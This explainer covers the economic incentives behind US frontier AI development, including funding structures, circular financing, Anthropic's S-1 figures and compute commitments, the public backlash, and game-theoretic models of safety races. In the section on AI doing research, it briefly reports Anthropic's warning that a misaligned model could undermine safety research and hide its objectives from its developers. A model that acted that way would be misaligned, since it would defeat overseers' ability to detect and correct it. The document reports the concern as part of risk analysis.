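# Economic incentives in frontier AI development and the public backlash against them in the United States

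## How frontier AI development is organized and paid for

Frontier AI development means building AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In the United States, a handful of companies do nearly all of it. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI laboratory xAI and its chatbot, Grok. The work costs so much that the companies must either raise money from outside investors or draw on the profits of an older business, and the people who supply the money expect fast growth. AI researchers, including some at these companies, have worried for years that the pace of development leaves too little time to make the models safe. Since late 2025, more of the American public has also objected, mostly over electricity bills, jobs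 and the influence of a few very rich people, and has voted on those concerns.

### What the money buys

A chatbot runs on a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers. Training produces those numbers. The developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time somebody types a question. A developer pays for training before the model brings in any revenue. It pays for inference every time someone uses the model, and many people use it for free. Both require compute, the industry's word for the chips, data centers and electricity that AI runs on.

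Most of the chips come from Nvidia, a Californian company. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a March funding announcement that its training and most of its inference ran on Nvidia's chips. It also named AMD, Amazon and Cerebras as suppliers and had its own chip in partnership with Broadcom. Developers rent much of their data center space from cloud providers, companies that lease out computing power. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI rents from all three, and also from Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer firm.

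Developers earn the money back in several ways. Consumers can pay monthly for a better version of a chatbot. In March 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so roughly one user in eighteen was paying. OpenAI had also begun to test advertising. It argues in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that people ask ChatGPT what to buy, and that a clearly labeled offer is useful to someone close to a decision. OpenAI has since reported in *The work now within reach* that it reaches more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses.

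Some businesses pay for staff accounts. Others connect their own software to the model through an API (application programming interface) and typically pay by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Programming makes up a large part of these sales, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had more than two million weekly users by March. At that time, businesses brought in over 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and the company expected business revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year.

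OpenAI described the arrangement to its investors as a flywheel in which more compute makes better models, better models make better products, and the products bring in the revenue that pays for more compute. This sales pitch leaves out what happens if one of the steps falls short, but it explains why a developer with a popular product still seeks tens of billions of dollars in outside funding.

### From research groups to listed companies

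OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission, as stated in OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Backers pledged $1 billion but had given only around $130 million by 2019, according to Founded, a business news site. That year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise the money it needed. Microsoft became its main backer and had invested more than $13 billion by 2025, according to The Decoder, a news site on AI.

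OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot brought AI to a mass audience, and its success quickly led Microsoft to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, according to *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI in turn became a key customer of Microsoft's cloud business. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, later made similar deals with Anthropic.

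On October 28, 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI reorganized. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and held 26% of its shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so those percentages are out of date. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lifted old limits on raising capital and ended Microsoft's exclusive rights as cloud provider. The reorganization removed the caps on investors' profits, and all shareholders now hold ordinary shares, according to Transformer's *What you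 need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), presented this as a gain for the mission because the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation has to spend on philanthropy. Its first commitment is $25 billion for health and protection against AI's risks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the foundation had sold too cheaply and that a fair price would have left it with more than half of the shares. Both arguments are about how much money the foundation ends up with. But the foundation also controls OpenAI, and it now gains when the share price rises, like any other shareholder. It also holds a warrant, a right to extra shares, that pays out if the price has grown more than tenfold after fifteen years.

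Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a public benefit corporation from the start. Anthropic (2026) describes its mission as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Like OpenAI, it needed partners with money and chips. Amazon now owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026), but their shares carry no votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share, held by a company they set up, that was to carry 50.1% of the voting power according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). How much the legal form of either OpenAI or Anthropic does for safety is disputed.

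In 2026 these businesses turned to the stock market. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Afterwards the company must publish regular accounts, and its share price changes every trading day. Anthropic disclosed on June 1 that it was preparing an IPO. OpenAI followed on June 8 with confidential paperwork but said it might wait, because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). SpaceX went public first, and its shares began trading on June 12. The IPO made a long-rumored merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, look more likely, according to Popa's *SpaceX-Tesla merger talk turns serious after the IPO* (2026). Musk holds 84% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Parekh (2026), a technology commentator.

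Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on November 19. The offering and a private sale to seven technology companies totaled about $119.5 billion. OpenAI has postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027. It is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after lowering both targets when interest fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

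Google and Meta are partial exceptions to this pattern. Both have been publicly traded for more than a decade, and their advertising businesses can pay for much of their AI work.

### How money moves among the companies

The same few companies act as investors, suppliers, customers and rivals. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by the time of the IPO, and Anthropic has promised to spend several times that on Amazon's computing services over ten years. Many of Anthropic's customers buy Claude through their Amazon accounts, and Amazon keeps a fee on those sales. Amazon also sells its own Nova models, which compete with Claude. Google is in much the same position with its Gemini models. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It added that these cloud providers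 might prioritize their own computing needs, and might learn things about Anthropic's operations that help their competing products. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes created the kind of deep conflict that regulators had worried about.

SpaceX rents compute to its rivals too. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to lease most of the capacity of a data center in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models, and in June Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, attributed the spare capacity to xAI's planning mistake of installing several generations of chips side by side, which made it hard to train Grok there and led xAI to move the work elsewhere.

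Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and to the clouds they rent from, and it has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. It has also invested in CoreWeave and then rented computing capacity back from it. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 came mostly from three companies, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon made $35 billion of its share conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, which gives OpenAI a direct financial reason to do one or the other soon.

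Critics call this pattern circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of a growing company, yet no outside customer has paid for anything. This works out if outside customers arrive later, but if they don't, the chipmaker loses the sales and the value of its stake in the developer at once. Investors worried about this in July 2026, after reports that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data center in Ohio and might separately finance $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases. Although both deals were still under discussion, Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning and the price of insurance against a default on its bonds jumped, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026).

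Some people in finance are not alarmed. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, told DW that the big companies' strong balance sheets reduce the near-term danger, and that shared interests help a new technology spread. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, saw real demand behind the spending and no risk to the industry as a whole. Their reassurance fits Microsoft or Alphabet, which have large profits from other products, better than it fits OpenAI or CoreWeave. It also addresses financial stability, while the companies' incentives matter more for the pace of AI development. Amazon profits whether Claude or Nova wins, and Nvidia profits whichever developer buys the most chips. Few, if any, of the companies in this circle would earn more if the whole field slowed down.

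### Some terms from economics and politics

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose choice causes it. For example, a man who burns his garden leaves saves himself a trip to the dump, but his neighbors breathe the smoke. Even without malice, he burns more than he would if he bore the harm from the smoke himself. Data center noise is an externality, and so is the harm to strangers when somebody misuses a model.

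In a collective-action problem, everyone in a group would be better off if they all did something, but each person does even better by leaving it to the others. For example, five people who share a kitchen all want it clean, but whoever scrubs it does all the work for a fifth of the benefit, so it stays dirty.

In AI, a race to the bottom is a situation in which each developer cuts safety because its competitors might, leaving all of them less safe than they would prefer. The same thing can happen to two pizza shops that compete on delivery time. One promises thirty minutes, the other promises twenty, and soon both have drivers running red lights. Neither shop sells many more pizzas than before, and both owners would prefer the old pace, but whichever slows down alone loses orders to the other. The example shows only that such a race could happen even if no one involved wants it. Determining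 whether American AI developers are in one requires evidence.

Political scientists use "populism" to mean a view of politics as a conflict between ordinary people and an elite that rules in its own interest. In the best-known definition, by the Dutch scholar Cas Mudde, the people are pure and the elite corrupt. Here the word is a description, not the insult it often is in newspapers, and a populist complaint may be correct. The American farmers who formed the People's Party in the 1890s, the original Populists, demanded a graduated income tax and the direct election of senators, and the country later adopted both.

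AI populism is the view that AI is a project of a wealthy elite, imposed on ordinary people without their consent. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia expressed this view in his victory speech in November 2026, when he spoke of "the titans of Silicon Valley" who "dig bunkers for themselves" while warning that their own product could end humanity (Curi 2026, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*). Nine months earlier, Lissner (2026), in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, had predicted that such anger would grow. She had gathered more than 300 Americans, many from swing states, to talk about foreign policy, and found that they wanted to talk about AI. Her participants were not a random sample and her article is an opinion piece, but later events have been fairly consistent with her prediction.

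### The backlash in outline

- **November 2025:** Electricity costs figure prominently in Virginia's election for governor, and Georgia Democrats win their first seats on the state's utility commission since 2007.
- **December 2025:** President Donald Trump signs an executive order to discourage state AI laws, partly by threatening to withhold federal funds.
- **January 2026:** Fellow progressives decline to back Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a moratorium, a temporary ban on building data centers, as Lissner notes.
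- **By August 2026:** Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, until recently a champion of the industry, halts approvals of some 1,800 data centers, according to Parekh (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.
- **August 25, 2026:** Elliott (2026), in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic*, reports that Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida are turning against data centers.
- **November 3, 2026:** Alongside the midterm elections, voters in ten states face 41 ballot measures on data centers, and in early returns about two dozen restrictive ones appear to pass, Curi reports.
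- **November 11, 2026:** Josh Hawley of Missouri becomes the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium, as Mathis notes in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

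## Why a developer earns more by moving faster

If the whole field slowed down, the companies that sell chips and data center space to AI developers would lose sales. The best evidence of what a single developer would lose by slowing down alone is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. An American company must file a Form S-1 before its IPO to describe its business, accounts and risks to regulators and future shareholders. Anthropic's is especially useful because the company does little besides build and sell AI models, while Google's accounts mix AI with search advertising and SpaceX's mix it with rockets.

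*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic added its results for July through September on November 2, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The table gives all three quarters. The first-quarter row is the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

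| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but nearly all of that loss involved no cash. It had raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. Over the same six months its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash, by Tully's account, and about $3.45 billion remained after it had paid for equipment. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than half of it from a funding round in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the cash at $131 billion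 and says Anthropic has spent very little of the $141 billion it has raised.

Anthropic is hurrying for several reasons other than being about to run out of money, and most of them apply to its rivals too.

### Costs that come before sales

The final training run is only part of what a developer spends on a new model before it can sell it. The developer also has to hire researchers, rent chips for months and run many small experiments, and it pays for all this whether or not the model turns out well. A film studio likewise pays for the whole film before it sells a ticket, and delaying the release doesn't reduce that cost.

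Compute is by far the largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, Tully notes, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. Revenue then grew faster than the compute bill, and by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $2.08 for each dollar.

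OpenAI was further from covering its costs in 2025. It had an operating loss of $20.92 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified; OpenAI has not filed them publicly. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. For the first quarter of 2026, The Information reported OpenAI revenue of about $5.7 billion, which Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* repeats. That was about $1 billion more than Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter.

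The cloud companies spend even more in advance. When they announced their 2025 results early in 2026, they forecast the year's capital spending, which is money for things that last for years, such as buildings and chips. Amazon forecast about $200 billion, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta, which builds mostly for its own use, $115 billion to $135 billion. Together that is roughly half a trillion dollars, though not all of it is for AI. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in half a year, because it rents nearly everything from companies that pay for the construction. Those companies need customers to fill the buildings, and chips lose value every year whether or not anyone uses them.

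### The short earning life of a model

High upfront costs reward speed more strongly because AI models lose their value quickly, unlike a railway line or a copper mine, which keeps its value for decades. The AI research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for models, falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

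If the cost falls 13-fold a year at a steady rate, it is 13^(−*t*/12) of the original after *t* months. It is about 81% of the original after one month, 28% after six and 8% after twelve.

An example shows how this could affect a model that comes out late. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the 13-fold rate. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion to train a model that would bring in $1 billion in its first month if it came out on time. Customers buy the same amount every month, the price falls at the rate Epoch AI estimates, and the developer withdraws the model after a year on sale. The example leaves out the cost of inference to keep the arithmetic short.

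If the model comes out on time, it brings in $1 billion in the first month, $808 million in the second, $652 million in the third, and $4.8 billion over the year. After training costs, the developer makes $2.8 billion. If the same model comes out six months late, rivals have already pushed the price down to 28% of its original level. The model then brings in only $277 million in the first month and $1.3 billion over the year, and the developer loses about $0.7 billion.

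The result depends heavily on how fast the price falls:

| Fall in price over a year | Result if on time | Result if six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $2.8 billion profit | $0.7 billion loss |
| 4-fold | $4.9 billion profit | $1.4 billion profit |
| 2-fold | $6.9 billion profit | $4.3 billion profit |
| No fall | $10 billion profit | $10 billion profit, six months later |

The top row is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI's estimate tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, often with a newer and smaller model, rather than the price a company charges. A developer can charge the same for its best model year after year, as long as that model keeps improving. Customers also buy more when prices fall. Anthropic's revenue for July through September was about twelve times that of a year earlier, which could not have happened if customers had bought a fixed amount at rapidly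 falling prices.

The example also assumes that another developer reached the same level of capability on time, which is the main reason a delay reduces earnings. If every developer were six months late, the price would not have fallen, and the model would earn about as much as planned.

### Customers who can leave

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of their contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A company that uses the model through an API may be able to switch by changing a few lines of code and checking that the new model does the job. Switching is harder for a company that has built its procedures around one developer's tools, but still far easier than replacing a payroll system.

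A developer's revenue can rise or fall quickly because customers can change how much they spend without signing a new contract. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to the models. He thinks users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions complaints about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and a seasonal dip in use. This is one writer's reading, and growth of 47% in three months is still fast. But if he is right, a few months with a less attractive model were enough to slow Anthropic's revenue growth noticeably.

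Anthropic has tried to keep its customers by offering businesses lower prices per token if they sign contracts for several years and commit to a minimum spend. If many accept, one disappointing model will hurt the company less.

### Cheap models that anyone can run

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. Many hosting companies can offer the same model, and none has to earn back the cost of training it, so competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running it.

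In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights and charged $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI was charging $60 for the same amount from o1, the model that R1 came closest to matching. Because R1's weights were open, users could also run it on their own machines instead of paying DeepSeek.

Free models limit what American developers can charge, but only for work that the free models do well enough. A law firm has no reason to pay for the most capable model to check the spelling in its letters, but a bank that wants an agent to rewrite its oldest software may have a very good reason to pay for it. A developer can charge a premium because its model is better than the best free one. That advantage shrinks with every open-weight release, and the developer can restore it only by releasing a better model.

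Some companies will pay more to avoid Chinese models because of security worries, or to have a supplier they can call when something breaks. But Anthropic's margins leave limited room for a price war, and the company warned in its filing that it might have to cut its prices, as Kahn notes. At the second quarter's ratio of $2.08 in revenue for each dollar of compute, halving every price would leave $1.04 to cover both that dollar and staff costs, if usage stayed the same.

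### Compute contracts that need growth

The largest figures in Anthropic's filing are for compute it has not yet used. By early November, the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, to be paid over roughly two decades. Paying for them would take all of Anthropic's revenue for about thirteen years at the third quarter's rate.

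Anthropic could avoid paying some of that. Tully looked at seven contracts in the October filing that totaled $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of them by value. It owes that $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers have committed to far less. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver.

Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to have the cash to meet its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline over time. Growth can slow for years and still be rapid if it starts high enough. But a developer with these contracts cannot choose to stay at its present size, even if it is already profitable in some quarters.

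Being short of compute is expensive, which gives developers a reason to sign such contracts despite the risk. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented on short contracts, which cost far more than its long ones, and a $2.0 billion accounting charge for a program that matches donations. Without the short-term compute, it might have had to turn customers away. The obvious way to avoid paying such prices again is to reserve more capacity years ahead, and within one week in the autumn Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion. Such contracts protect the company against shortages but make it more dependent on future growth.

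Anthropic has also begun to buy some chips itself and install them in data centers that other companies run. This may save money over time, but Tully points out that the chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost. If Anthropic ends up with chips it doesn't need, it will have to find another use for them, whereas a tenant could leave at the end of its lease.

### Shareholders and staff

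Anthropic sold shares in November at a price that valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If investors one day valued Anthropic at 25 times its yearly profit, as they might a successful company that has stopped growing quickly, it would need a profit of $60 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. Its revenue, before any costs, was running at about $68 billion a year, so investors who bought at that price were counting on a great deal of growth.

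They disagree on how much. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quoted a comment about "wildly different opinions" on Anthropic's future profits. It reported that the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The shares ended the day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Needham, an investment bank, set a price target of $150.

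Shareholders cannot simply order Anthropic to speed up. As a public benefit corporation, it must consider its mission and the people its conduct affects as well as shareholders' interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the board. On most other matters, the founders can outvote everyone else through their special share. If Anthropic missed a quarter's forecast because it had delayed a model for safety testing, investors could sell their shares but could not vote the founders out. The company also has enough cash to do without new investors for a while.

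A falling share price could do more damage by driving staff away. Developers pay their researchers partly in shares, and Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). The value of the shares they keep still depends on the share price. If it drops, they have a reason to consider other offers, which can be enormous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, but few people doubt that the best researchers are very expensive to hire.

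Besides money, many researchers want to work on the most capable models with the most chips, so a company that falls behind loses some of its appeal even if it pays well. Those who leave take their knowledge with them, which makes it harder for the company to catch up. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks. Nearly every company does, but at an AI developer a small number of people can make an unusually large difference, at least as long as people do the research.

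### When AI does the research

Anthropic expects that to change. Its paper *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing more and more of its development work to its own models, and reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is an imperfect measure of progress. Anthropic says the trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, but that this has not happened and is not inevitable.

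Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the core of Anthropic's business plan is this last step, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. In the November amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework, for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Crossing that threshold would trigger extra safety rules.

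If AI speeds up AI research, an early lead may grow. A developer might be six months ahead of an equally skilled rival when it builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. The rival would build an equally good model six months later. In those six months, the leader would do a year's worth of work at the old pace, so its lead would grow from six months of ordinary work to twelve. A second doubling of research speed would double the lead again.

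In this simple version, though, the follower reaches every milestone exactly six months after the leader, even as the gap in capability grows. Whether the leader gets much richer depends on how much more customers will pay for that larger gap. The follower might also shorten the delay, since it can hire the leader's staff, read its papers and study its products. But the leader could use its extra revenue to buy compute that the follower then can't get. Nobody has good evidence yet on which effect is stronger, but a developer that believes a lead will grow has a strong reason to get one now.

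Anthropic also told investors about the dangers of this plan. By Ortutay's count, 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks to the business, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic wrote that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and the company fears that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could undermine that work. As models get better at hiding their objectives, Anthropic may also become less able to tell whether they are misaligned.

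Lawyers list many risks in these filings because shareholders can sue over dangers a company did not disclose, so the filing's length is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays the danger, covering the risk of extinction briefly and treating most problems with the models' aims as routine. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, an estimate that is hard to dismiss as legal caution.

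Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Investors who buy its shares gain if the plan works and can lose only what they paid. If it goes badly enough, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares, which is a very large externality. Anthropic's stated view, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, is that any deliberate slowdown has to involve the whole industry.

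### Doubts about the reward

Some observers think developers overestimate how much they gain by moving fast. In June 2026, as Anthropic began the process of going public, some of its customers were complaining about the cost of AI. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% reported disappointing savings from AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Altman called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

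Anthropic's later results do not fit a general retreat by customers. Revenue rose by nearly half in the following quarter, and by the end of September more than 11,900 customers were each spending at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year before. This growth does not prove that those customers were getting their money's worth, because companies can buy a fashionable product for some time before they work out whether it saves them anything, and they may stop buying it if it doesn't.

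A more serious doubt is whether developers make a profit. According to Augment Pulse, Anthropic reportedly told investors in the summer of 2025 not to expect a profitable year before 2028. It made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, much sooner than that forecast implied, but lost money again in the third, only because of the $2.0 billion accounting charge. OpenAI's 2025 results were far worse. So far, owners and employees have gained much more from the rising value of their shares than the companies have earned by selling AI, and share prices depend on what investors expect. A developer that waited for solid profits before expanding might find that its rivals had already raised the money and reserved the compute.

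Being first may not bring a lasting advantage. ChatGPT made OpenAI the best-known name in AI, and OpenAI still had more revenue than Anthropic at the start of 2026. By June, Anthropic had taken the lead, largely because it had concentrated early on business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Those customers pay more, which helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI without being first with a chatbot. Axios added that the lead "could be fleeting", since Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Parekh, comparing the two companies to Coke and Pepsi, wrote that Anthropic had become the Coke "for now".

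If leads are so short, a developer might do better to let others pay for the most expensive research and follow a few months later at lower cost, much as the makers of open-weight models do. But followers have to charge less than leaders, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed contracts and sold shares on the assumption that they will charge leaders' prices. Although a short lead is worth less than a lasting one, it can put more pressure on a developer, which has to win the lead again with each new model.

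## How competition shifts effort from safety to speed

A developer that has to regain its lead with every new model may try to save time by doing less safety work. Whether this helps the developer depends partly on what its rivals do. Economists treat such situations as games, in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies are racing to build a very powerful AI model. The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. If the race ends in catastrophe, neither gets anything. Each company chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to work cautiously or go fast. The numbers are illustrative.

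If both companies are cautious, each wins half the time and the risk of catastrophe is 4%, so each can expect 0.96 × 50 = 48. Each company that goes fast adds 10 percentage points of risk. If only one goes fast, it wins 70% of the time and the risk is 14%, so it can expect 0.86 × 70 = 60.2 and its cautious rival can expect 25.8. If both go fast, each wins half the time and the risk is 24%, so each can expect 38.

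| A company's own choice | If the rival is cautious | If the rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 48 | 25.8 |
| Fast | 60.2 | 38 |

Going fast is better by 12.2 in both columns, so both companies go fast and expect 38 each, although they would expect 48 each if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies going fast is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A promise to be cautious would not help much, because each company could still gain 12.2 by breaking it.

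When a company speeds up against a cautious rival, its chance of winning rises by 20 points, which is worth 17.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. The extra risk reduces that gain by 5. The rival loses the same 17.2, plus another 5 from the extra risk. The fast company's gain therefore comes mostly from its rival's loss, and the company has no reason to consider the half of the added risk that falls on the rival.

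The companies race because speed greatly improves a company's chance of winning and adds only moderate danger. If the fast company won 55% of the time instead of 70%, both companies would choose caution. Against a cautious rival, a company would expect 48 from caution and 47.3 from speed. Against a fast rival, it would expect 38.7 from caution and 38 from speed. Speed becomes the better choice when the fast company's chance of winning rises above a threshold of just under 56%.

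If the winning chance is again 70% but each fast company adds 40 points of risk instead of 10, a company that goes fast against a cautious rival expects 39.2. If both go fast, the risk reaches 84% and each expects 8. A company that stayed cautious against a fast rival would expect 16.8. Caution is again the better choice whatever the rival does, and it becomes so once each fast company adds more than about 27 points of risk.

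In a catastrophe, these companies lose only the prize. Harm to everyone else is an externality, so it doesn't affect their decision. If a catastrophe cost each company more than 122 on top of the lost prize, for example in damages to victims, both would choose caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a more elaborate model of the same problem, also finds that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability may be a weak deterrent against the largest disasters.

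The game also leaves out any benefit from getting the technology sooner. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) includes one. In one case, teams that ignore safety work 1.5 times as fast, and the final prize matters far more than profits along the way. If ignoring safety carries a risk of disaster below 33%, the teams are better off as a group when they all ignore it, because they reach the prize so much sooner. If the risk is above 78%, they choose safety without any regulation. The teams ignore safety against their collective interest only when the risk is between those figures.

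### The first well-known model

Most later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford report that *AI & Society* published in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

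The danger depends on three other numbers:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- *μ* is the highest capability a team can have. When *μ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. On the other hand, it now runs an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

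*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

In the model, each team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), where *μ* is the importance of capability relative to safety, *n* is the number of teams, and *e* is the enmity between them. If the result is 1 or more, the teams choose full safety. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 1 and removes the risk.

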